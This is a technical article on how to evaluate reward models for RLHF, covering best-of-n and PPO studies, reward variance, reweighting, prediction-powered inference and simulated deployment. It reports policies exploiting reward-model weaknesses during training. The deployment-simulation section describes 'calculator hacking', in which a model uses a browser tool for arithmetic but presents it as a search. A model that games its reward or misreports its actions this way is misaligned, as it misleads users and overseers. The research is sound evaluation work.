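The benefit for best-of-n was largest in mathematics, where accuracy on other kinds of prompts predicted little. The average benefit for PPO was almost zero. One explanation from the paper is that during PPO, training on one kind of prompt affects answers to the others, because all the prompts update the same policy. In best-of-n, selecting a mathematics answer doesn't affect the chat answers.

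Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation for accuracy, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Part of the gain comes from having more data, but more responses per prompt were usually better than more prompts even when the total number of responses was fixed. When the researchers instead fixed the number of comparisons raters made, the benefit for best-of-n faded quickly as responses per prompt increased, and PPO showed no clear benefit. Expected calibration error predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

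The experiment benefits from a known true reward, but its reward models differ in an unusual way. Randomly flipped labels make a model worse at everything, so almost any test can detect the damage. Real candidates differ in their base models and data, and each may have its own exploitable weakness. In another appendix, Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation for best-of-n among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among those built on language models of different sizes. They suggest that the first group was too similar in accuracy. A developer comparing a shortlist of good candidates faces the same difficulty.

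### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used people's votes as the outcome. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first is 16,038 comparisons of responses from 20 language models, made by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. The second is 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, with 32 responses to each from a single language model.

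The researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different well-known reward model. The Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them by score. The top response became the preferred one in a training pair, and the rejected one came from a random place in the ranking. The researchers then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models and three untrained ones in 12,190 votes over six days.

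The best of the nine trained models had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst had 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, brought no measurable improvement over it.

Pairwise accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the Arena scores best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable answers predicted them less well. Each reward model also ranked the 20 language models, but how closely its ranking matched the human one had almost no relation to the Arena scores. A reward model can rank whole language models correctly while making many mistakes on individual responses, and training uses the individual responses.

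A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories predicted results after optimization better than its average accuracy did. When Frick and colleagues gave the most weight to the categories with the lowest accuracy, the correlation with those results rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation is probably inflated. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome, but the researchers had chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores. A negative correlation within such a narrow group doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

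The human comparisons resembled the final evaluation. Most of the training prompts came from the same collection of Chatbot Arena prompts as the test comparisons, and users of the same website supplied both the labels and the final votes. Accuracy predicted the outcome even though the test responses came from 20 other language models rather than from the policy. Direct preference optimization may have made the outcome easier to predict, because the policy in this experiment trained on a fixed set of its own early responses and the reward models did not score its later ones.

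### Reward models and policies with different origins

*RewardBench 2* reports a larger test of best-of-n and a separate test of PPO. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages that people sent to a chatbot. If the prompts had come from the benchmarks used to measure the policy, the overlap could have inflated the correlation between reward model results and policy results.

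For best-of-n, the researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet gone through preference training. They measured the chosen responses on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Performance on these benchmarks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, and such a wide range raises the correlation. The researchers also deliberately chose a relatively weak generator, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

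The PPO runs used 17 reward models and all started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The best-of-16 scores below come from a different set of benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly with the PPO scores.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
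| Three built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses. When used for PPO training, they did worse than every well-trained Tulu-based model, and one of them barely improved the policy. Without the three deliberately poor models, benchmark scores correlate with outcomes at 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO.

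Most of that negative correlation comes from the differences between groups. Within the first row, benchmark scores vary by 19 points but PPO results by only 1.2, so a better score made almost no difference. The benchmark was still useful for rejecting the worst reward models. The Llama-based models also scored high on four other tests, including RewardBench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

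The paper recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a base model from the policy's own line of development. This is sensible, but the evidence comes from three reward models built on one other language model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 also come from the same pretrained model, so the experiment shows that different later training can be enough to cause a problem, but not how a reward model from an unrelated family would do. The paper reports each reward model's best checkpoint across several settings, which may hide later overoptimization.

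The paper doesn't establish why policies trained with the Llama-based reward models did poorly. One possible factor is that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model. The researchers measured this preference by having reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the models by training data. In PPO, this preference could shift the policy towards another model's style without making its answers more correct. It could also distort results on a test set in which one family wrote most of the preferred responses, so the benchmark takes its responses from a varied pool of models.

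### Correct rankings that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose the policy gives the panicking user the warm response half the time and the blunt one half the time. One reward model scores the warm response 0.9 and the blunt one 0.1, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so both have perfect accuracy on this pair. In the simplest form of policy training, each step pushes a response up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The average is 0.5 for both models, so the push on the warm response is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the first and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second. Learning is therefore 40 times slower at first with the second model.

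Multiplying every score by 40 would fix this example, and developers often bring reward models to a common scale. But rescaling by the overall spread doesn't help when a reward model gives very different scores to responses that the policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to the ones it usually writes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

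(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on the training time is ten times longer. The paper also proves, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. It also shows that which of two reward models trains the policy faster can change with the starting policy, because variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write. Best-of-n, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

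The accompanying experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human preferences. The researchers trained five reward models. Some of the training comparisons were between the policy's own responses, and the rest were between other language models' responses in UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores compressed into a narrower range, which kept its ranking perfect.

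| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The two accuracy columns rank the five trained models in nearly opposite order (Spearman correlation −0.9). A developer who tested on UltraFeedback's responses would have chosen the reward model with the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses. The researchers report that such models were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

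The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, some of the trained models did better than ArmoRM with its normal scores, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass correlated strongly with reward variance (Pearson correlation 0.83) but not with accuracy on the policy's responses (−0.28). A simple average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of response had the highest correlation, 0.94.

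The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to make their point. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together, so their results can't show which matters more. But the experiment shows that a developer can't, in general, infer variance from accuracy or accuracy from variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training raised that model's own scores the most, but this didn't carry over to the true reward.

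These findings seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who gained little by testing on the policy's own responses. The likely reason is that their reward models differed because of flipped labels. Flipped labels damage a reward model's judgment of all responses, so the source of the test responses hardly matters. The reward models here differed in whose responses they had trained on, and which one looked best depended on the source of the test responses.

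### Mistakes among the best responses

Accuracy on the starting policy's responses may still be a poor guide to later training, because training is meant to improve the policy. Zhang and colleagues study the usual training objective, the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, so a lower β favours high scores more strongly.

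Suppose the scores of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training, 21% of the policy's responses come from what was originally the top tenth if β = 0.5, and 63% do if β = 0.1. Both responses are in that top tenth in only 1% of random pairs from the starting policy, but in 40% of random pairs from the policy trained with β = 0.1. A test on pairs from the starting policy therefore gives very little information about the reward model's accuracy on the comparisons it will have to get right.

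Zhang and colleagues calculate that errors among the best responses do little harm while the policy stays close to its starting point, but much more as it moves away. A reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance. They assume that responses of equal quality always get equal scores, so their analysis leaves out errors such as a preference for long answers.

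Their experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model checks each response against the criteria, and the score is the share of the total weight that the response earns. GPT-4.1 drafted each rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it by comparing pairs of responses from other language models. The researchers tested the rubrics on responses from the starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model in the same family. They then trained the policy and measured how often it beat Qwen3-8B on general prompts.

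| How the rubrics were made | Accuracy, starting policy | Accuracy, stronger model | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| One pair of good responses | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Four varied pairs of excellent responses | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |

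This is close to a test at two stages of training, with the stronger model standing in for a later version of the policy. Accuracy was about 20 to 26 points lower on the stronger model's responses. Ties count as errors here, and rubrics often give two good responses the same score, so the figures below 50% don't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing.

The table gives less support to accuracy on better responses as the better predictor. That accuracy correctly ranks the pair of excellent responses above the pair of good ones, where accuracy on the starting policy's responses would mislead. But it misorders the last two rows, and both accuracy columns have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the win rate. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the final responses, so the win rates may partly reflect preferences shared by the rubrics and the judgments.

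Better responses are easy to get from a stronger language model, but they may not help train an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from other models to 5,000 from the policy, and the resulting reward model guided the policy no better. They note that other developers have succeeded with far larger collections of up to 20 million examples.

### What to match for each use

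For best-of-n, matching the kind of prompt matters most. Responses from a varied set of generators seem to be good enough, and several labelled responses per prompt are better than two. Best-of-n involves no training, so a developer can also measure the outcome directly. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 300 prompts, the reward model picks one, and raters compare it with one chosen at random from the other 15. If they prefer the selected response 65% of the time, the margin of error is about five points. Running this test on each shortlisted reward model probably costs less than building a benchmark.

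For reinforcement learning, the results from Frick and colleagues favour test prompts and raters that match the final use, although the study tested only nine reward models, too few to establish this. The evidence for using the policy's own responses is mixed. Using them matters most when the candidate reward models were trained on responses from different generators. The developer should also include comparisons between very good responses, because an ordinary sample from the starting policy contains few such responses.

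The developer can also run two checks without labels. One is to compare the base models of the reward model and the policy. The other is to put all the candidates' scores on a common scale and compute the variance of each candidate's scores over the policy's responses. Training may be slow if the variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee good results.

A short training run gives the most direct evidence. The developer trains the policy against each of two or three candidate reward models, saves it at several points, and has raters label pairs of responses from each saved version. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 74% on the starting policy's responses, 70% after 200 steps, and 56% after 1,000. The developer has a reason to stop well before 1,000 steps or to retrain the reward model on the new comparisons. Each candidate needs its own saved versions because the policy learns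 to give different responses under each one. Raters should also compare the saved versions with the starting policy, since accuracy can fall just because the responses have become closer in quality.

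## Estimating performance in use from data that do not match it

A developer about to deploy a reward model often has thousands of labelled comparisons from earlier projects, many new prompts and responses without labels, and money for a few hundred new labels. The old comparisons differ from those the model will judge in use. Several methods combine the old labelled data with the new, mostly unlabelled data, but they rely on different assumptions about what has stayed the same between the two.

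### Reweighting the old comparisons

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can count the kinds of comparison that will be common in use more heavily:

weighted accuracy = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

The input x is a prompt and its two responses, p_use and p_test are the probabilities of x in use and in the test data, and cᵢ is 1 if the model picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) shows that a weighted average of this kind has the right expected value under covariate shift, where the probability of each label given the input is the same in both settings. Every kind of input that occurs in use must also have some chance of appearing in the test data.

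Suppose a test set of 1,000 comparisons is 80% chat and 20% code, but the service will get 30% chat and 70% code. Each chat comparison gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and each code comparison gets 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The model in the earlier example was right on 80% of chat and 55% of code, so weighting lowers its estimated accuracy from 75% to 62.5%.

The price is precision, because 200 comparisons now carry 70% of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision:

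(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) = 390

The 95% margin of error grows from 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points. Labelling another 200 code comparisons would reduce it to 3.5 points, while another 200 chat comparisons would leave it at 4.9.

When the data have no neat categories, a developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) used logistic regression for this in experiments that trained models on weighted data. The weighted models did worse mainly because the effective sample sizes were small, not because the weights were hard to estimate. Using fewer input features tended to raise the effective sample size. This is a reason to weight a reward model's test set by a few categories that affect accuracy instead of by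 every detail of the text.

Kimura and Hino also describe raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 to stabilize them in training. In the chat and code example, a power of ½ would increase the effective sample size from 390 to 747. But it would correct for only part of the change in the mix, so the estimate would be 69.2% instead of 62.5%.

Reweighted data can also mislead a developer who uses them to choose settings. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the validation errors in this way. This makes the estimate nearly unbiased, but an unbiased estimate can still be wrong in the same direction most of the time. Suppose a difficult kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the test pool and 5% of use, so its weight is 50. About 37% of test sets of 1,000 comparisons would contain no such prompt and would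 make the model look too good.

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found that on most datasets with a biased sample, skewed estimates led to too high a value of the regularization parameter, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the problem with a control variate, a correction based on a second quantity whose true average is known. The correction made the estimate less variable and led to better settings.

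### When no weights help

Weighting cannot estimate accuracy on legal prompts if the old data contain none. Suppose legal prompts will make up 10% of use and the model's weighted accuracy on everything else is 70%. Its overall accuracy could be from 63% to 73%, depending on its accuracy on legal prompts. Only labelled comparisons on legal prompts can narrow that range.

Weights on inputs can't correct for a change of raters either. In the earlier example of warm and blunt responses, the inputs are identical, so every weight is 1 and the weighted accuracy stays at 70%, although the accuracy in use is 40%. If the old data record each rater's group, and the same groups appear in use but in different proportions, the developer can also weight by group. This assumes that the new members of each group judge like the old ones.

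*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights a language model's results on an existing programming benchmark to predict its score on a new one. Its premise is that, for a fixed language model and metric, expected performance depends only on the distribution of prompts. A reward model's accuracy also depends on who wrote the responses and who judged them, so weighting by prompt leaves out some of what can change between evaluation and use.

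### A few hundred fresh labels

Labelling a random sample of the new comparisons avoids these assumptions, provided the sample comes from actual use and the right people label it. The table gives the precision of the accuracy estimate for a reward model with 75% accuracy. The last column shows the lead one model needs over another to reach two standard errors if they disagree on 20% of the comparisons.

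| Fresh labels | Standard error | 95% margin | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 points | 12.0 points | 12.6 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 6.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

Even 100 labels would be enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60%, but 400 are too few to distinguish two good candidates that are three points apart. In the chat and code example, about 375 fresh labels would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 reweighted ones.

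Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. The developer sorts the comparisons into groups with different expected accuracy, samples each group in proportion to its size, and weights the group averages by size. Suppose a reward model's two scores are far apart on half the comparisons and close on the other half, and it is right on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second. With 400 labels, stratifying by the score difference reduces the margin of error from 4.2 to 4.0 percentage points, about as much as adding 55 labels would without stratifying.

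Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much sorting response pairs into ten bins by score improved estimates on data from AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3. They estimated a win rate, which is how often people preferred a designated response in each pair, rather than a reward model's accuracy. Two language models had scored every pair. The researchers hid the human labels, revealed a quarter of them, and compared the resulting estimate with the average of all the labels. The mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high without the bins as with them. For samples of this size, an evaluator who didn't use the bins would need about 5% to 40% more labels to get the same error.

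In theory, the best allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example above, this would change the split from 200 and 200 to 152 and 248, but it would shrink the margin by only another tenth of a point.

The standard deviations are also unknown before labelling. Liu and colleagues inferred them from the judges' stated probabilities, and on preference data the effect ranged from 7% less error to 4% more. On 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, it ranged from 50% less error to 72% more. In the worst case, people accepted only 77% of one group of answers, but the scores for that group were close to 1, and the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5. An overconfident reward model would cause the same mistake, so sampling each group in proportion to its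 size is safer.

Using more bins can increase the error. With 100 labels, splitting each of HelpSteer3's four task groups into ten bins would make 40 groups, 30 of which would get only two labels. Five bins gave a lower error than ten.

### Combining a few human labels with many from a model

A language model can label all the new comparisons at little cost, but it makes mistakes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's labels agreed with human ones on 68.34% of the comparisons in a Chatbot Arena dataset. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure how far such a judge's average is off, then corrects it. The formula, adapted from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

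estimate = λ × (average of g over unlabelled comparisons) + average of (c − λg) over labelled ones

For each comparison, c is 1 if the reward model agrees with the human label, and g is 1 if it agrees with the judge's label. λ sets how much weight the judge's labels get.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 new comparisons and the reward model agrees with it on 80% of them. People label another 400, and on these the reward model agrees with the people 72% of the time and with the judge 78%. The judge's labels therefore overstate the reward model's agreement with people by six points, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels and is 72%.

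The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased, because the labelled and unlabelled comparisons come from the same distribution. The precision the judge adds depends on how often it agrees with people. The next table assumes 400 human labels, a very large unlabelled set, and a reward model that is right 75% of the time, whether people or the judge decide what is right. Human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

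| Judge's agreement with people | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 90% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

With a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, using λ = 1 is worse than ignoring the judge, and the best λ (0.15) helps very little.

In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the data. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) proves that in large samples, with a suitably estimated weight, the variance is no higher than with the human labels alone. The paper also extends the method to other measures of a classifier, such as AUROC, and to labelled and unlabelled inputs with different distributions.

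Stratifying and correcting use much of the same information. Without score bins, the simplest correction that Liu and colleagues tested reduced the mean squared error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced it by only 1% to 3.5%, and corrections estimated from the labels did no better than the plain stratified average. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and the plain stratified average, and adding a correction only if it proves useful.

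The developer should also decide which comparisons to label before seeing any of the labels. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most methods of this kind assume that earlier judgments did not influence what was labeled next, although some newer ones allow it. Liu and colleagues found that when a first batch of labels guided how the rest were allocated, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time on the question-answering systems.

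### Labels for an older policy's responses

A developer may want to evaluate a new policy when people have labelled only an old policy's responses. Estimating one policy's performance from data collected with another is called off-policy evaluation. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) presents a method for estimating a new language model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response to an opponent's.

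Prediction-powered inference is biased here if the judge's average error differs between the two policies' responses. Suppose the judge overrates long responses by 12 points and short ones by two, and half of the old policy's responses are long. The correction from the old policy's responses therefore subtracts seven points. If 90% of the new policy's responses are long, the right correction is 11 points, so the estimate is four points too high.

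In principle, we could fix this by weighting each old response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens 2% less likely, the weight is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and if it makes each 2% more likely, the weight is about 20,000. A few old responses then dominate the estimate, and most have almost no effect on it. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

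OTROPE weights the old responses by their similarity to the new ones:

1. An embedding model computes an embedding of each prompt with its pair of responses.
2. The method calculates the distance between every labelled old example and every unlabelled new one.
3. It chooses weights for the old examples that make their weighted distribution as close as possible to the distribution of new ones. The measure is the cost of moving one distribution onto the other, which is the subject of optimal transport.
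4. It takes the judge's average result on the new examples and adds the weighted average of the human result minus the judge's result on the old ones.

In its simplest form, step 3 matches each new example to the nearest old one, because that moves it the shortest distance. An old example's weight is then the share of new examples matched to it. The researchers use a smoothed version that spreads each match over several neighbours. In the example above, about 90% of the weight would go to long responses, and the correction would be about 11 points.

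The method needs old examples wherever new ones fall in the embedding space, and it needs the judge's errors to change gradually across that space. The second condition can fail when a true answer and a false one on the same topic have similar embeddings, because a judge that misses factual errors will be wrong only about the false one. If the new policy makes more factual errors than the old one, the correction will then be too small. The prompts and the human standard must also be the same for both policies. If the judge is accurate everywhere, poor weights do little harm because there is almost nothing to correct.

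Xiang and colleagues built test cases from RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena by treating some of the language models as the old policy and others as the new one. A group of small language models served as the judge. The table shows the error in the estimated win rate, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses (RewardBench 2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Arena) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Arena) |
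|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability weights only | 26.3 points | 27.3 points | 41.4 points | 27.2 points |
| Probability weights and judge | 12.9 points | 12.5 points | 8.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 points | 13.9 points | 8.6 points | 7.5 points |
| OTROPE | 7.1 points | 10.3 points | 4.9 points | 1.0 points |

The first two rows use weights estimated with a classifier, because the models' own probabilities were unavailable. OTROPE had the lowest error in every column, although for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone its results varied so much between runs that its lead there may be due to chance. Both the judge and the transport weights contribute to its accuracy. In the first column, the judge without any correction was off by 25.6 points, and the transport weights without a judge were off by 25.8.

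The errors on RewardBench 2 are still large in absolute terms. OTROPE used 1,600 old labels to reach an average error of 7.1 points. If the true win rate is near 50%, about 32 fresh labels on the new policy's own responses would give the same error. By the same calculation, matching OTROPE's error would take about 15 fresh labels in the second column, 65 in the third and 1,600 in the last. A developer who can get a hundred fresh labels should usually prefer them, since they can't know beforehand whether their case will resemble the second column or the last.

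The experiments measured language models, not reward models. The formula would also work if the reward model's agreement with people replaced the win rate and its agreement with a judge replaced the judge's verdict. But a reward model's mistakes may change less gradually across an embedding space than a policy's win rate does. Someone would have to test this on old and new policies that both have human labels.

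### Realistic inputs from past conversations

All these methods need a sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to get it before a new language model has any users. The developers take recent conversations with the previous model, remove account details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Automated graders then measure how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and these rates are the forecast for the release.

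*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It compares 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with the rates observed after release. There were no forecasts for GPT-5, which only supplied conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, with 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search.

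OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. This supports testing on ordinary inputs when the goal is to predict ordinary use.

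The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4's rates would equal the previous model's. It was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates change that much, and a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

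Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment to separate errors caused by the simulation from those caused by changes in the conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations from one deployment to the next would have made the estimates wrong by at most a factor of about 2.5, so past conversations were a fairly good substitute for future ones, at least between successive versions of one product. Developers without their own past conversations can use public ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

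OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A million simulated replies would contain about five cases at that rate. If a behaviour occurred once in ten million messages, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no cases. The data also exclude some kinds of use, including business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let their data be used to improve models.

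These experiments forecast the behaviour of language models and did not evaluate any reward model, so it is an inference that the same procedure would make good test sets for reward models. A developer could cut off recent conversations after a user's message, have the policy write two or more replies to each, and compare the reward model's choices with people's. All the replies would then come from the policy that the reward model has to judge, which is hard to arrange by splitting old data. If the reward model will be used only in training, the developer can take the prompts from the training set instead.

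The simulation supplies the inputs but not the labels. OpenAI's graders looked for specific faults, and counting faults doesn't show which of two acceptable replies a person would prefer. People would still have to label the pairs, and the estimate would be as precise as one from any fresh sample of the same size.

Evaluating agents takes more work because their replies depend on files, websites and other tools that change. For agents that write code, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools, with access to the original records and a copy of the code. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had no such access. The same approach could supply runs for testing a reward model on agents.

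### Separate data for choosing and for reporting

Choosing the model that scores highest on a test set inflates that model's score, even when the test set matches the data in use. Suppose ten checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) all have a true accuracy of 75%, and each pair gives different answers on 10% of comparisons. On 400 test comparisons, the highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score about 1.7 percentage points above its true accuracy.

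The same applies to thresholds. A preference classifier might label comparisons by itself when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to people. If the developer picks the lowest threshold that gives 90% accuracy on a test set, accuracy above that threshold will probably be lower on new data. If the threshold was chosen on a random holdout and the classifier is overconfident on new responses, even more mistakes will pass without review.

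With 600 fresh labels, a developer could use 200 to choose the checkpoint and threshold and keep 400 for the final score. The developer should divide them by the same rule as the main split, so that prompts meant to be new in the final test don't also appear in the data used for choosing. If there are too few fresh labels to divide, the developer should choose on the random holdout and keep all the fresh labels for reporting. The choice may be slightly worse, but it won't bias the reported accuracy.

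*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that language-model benchmarks publish the usual average alongside a score that weights each task by its share of actual use. A full report on a reward model could also give both scores, as in this invented example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Best-of-16 selection among a new policy's responses, with 30% chat and 70% code prompts, for six months |
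| Split rule, and when the developer set it | No prompts or generators in common with the training data; set before training |
| Size of the matched test | 400 comparisons, 400 prompts, one generator, 25 raters |
| Accuracy on the random holdout | 76.0% ± 1.9 points (2,000 comparisons) |
| Accuracy on the matched test | 70.5% ± 4.5 points |
| Data for choosing the checkpoint | Another 200 matched comparisons |
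| Data for choosing the threshold | None, because this use has no threshold |

The margins in the example treat the comparisons as independent, but there are only 25 raters, so many comparisons share one. A better method is to draw raters at random with replacement many times, recalculate the accuracy for each draw, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. If the developer reweighted the test, the report should also give the weights and the effective sample size.
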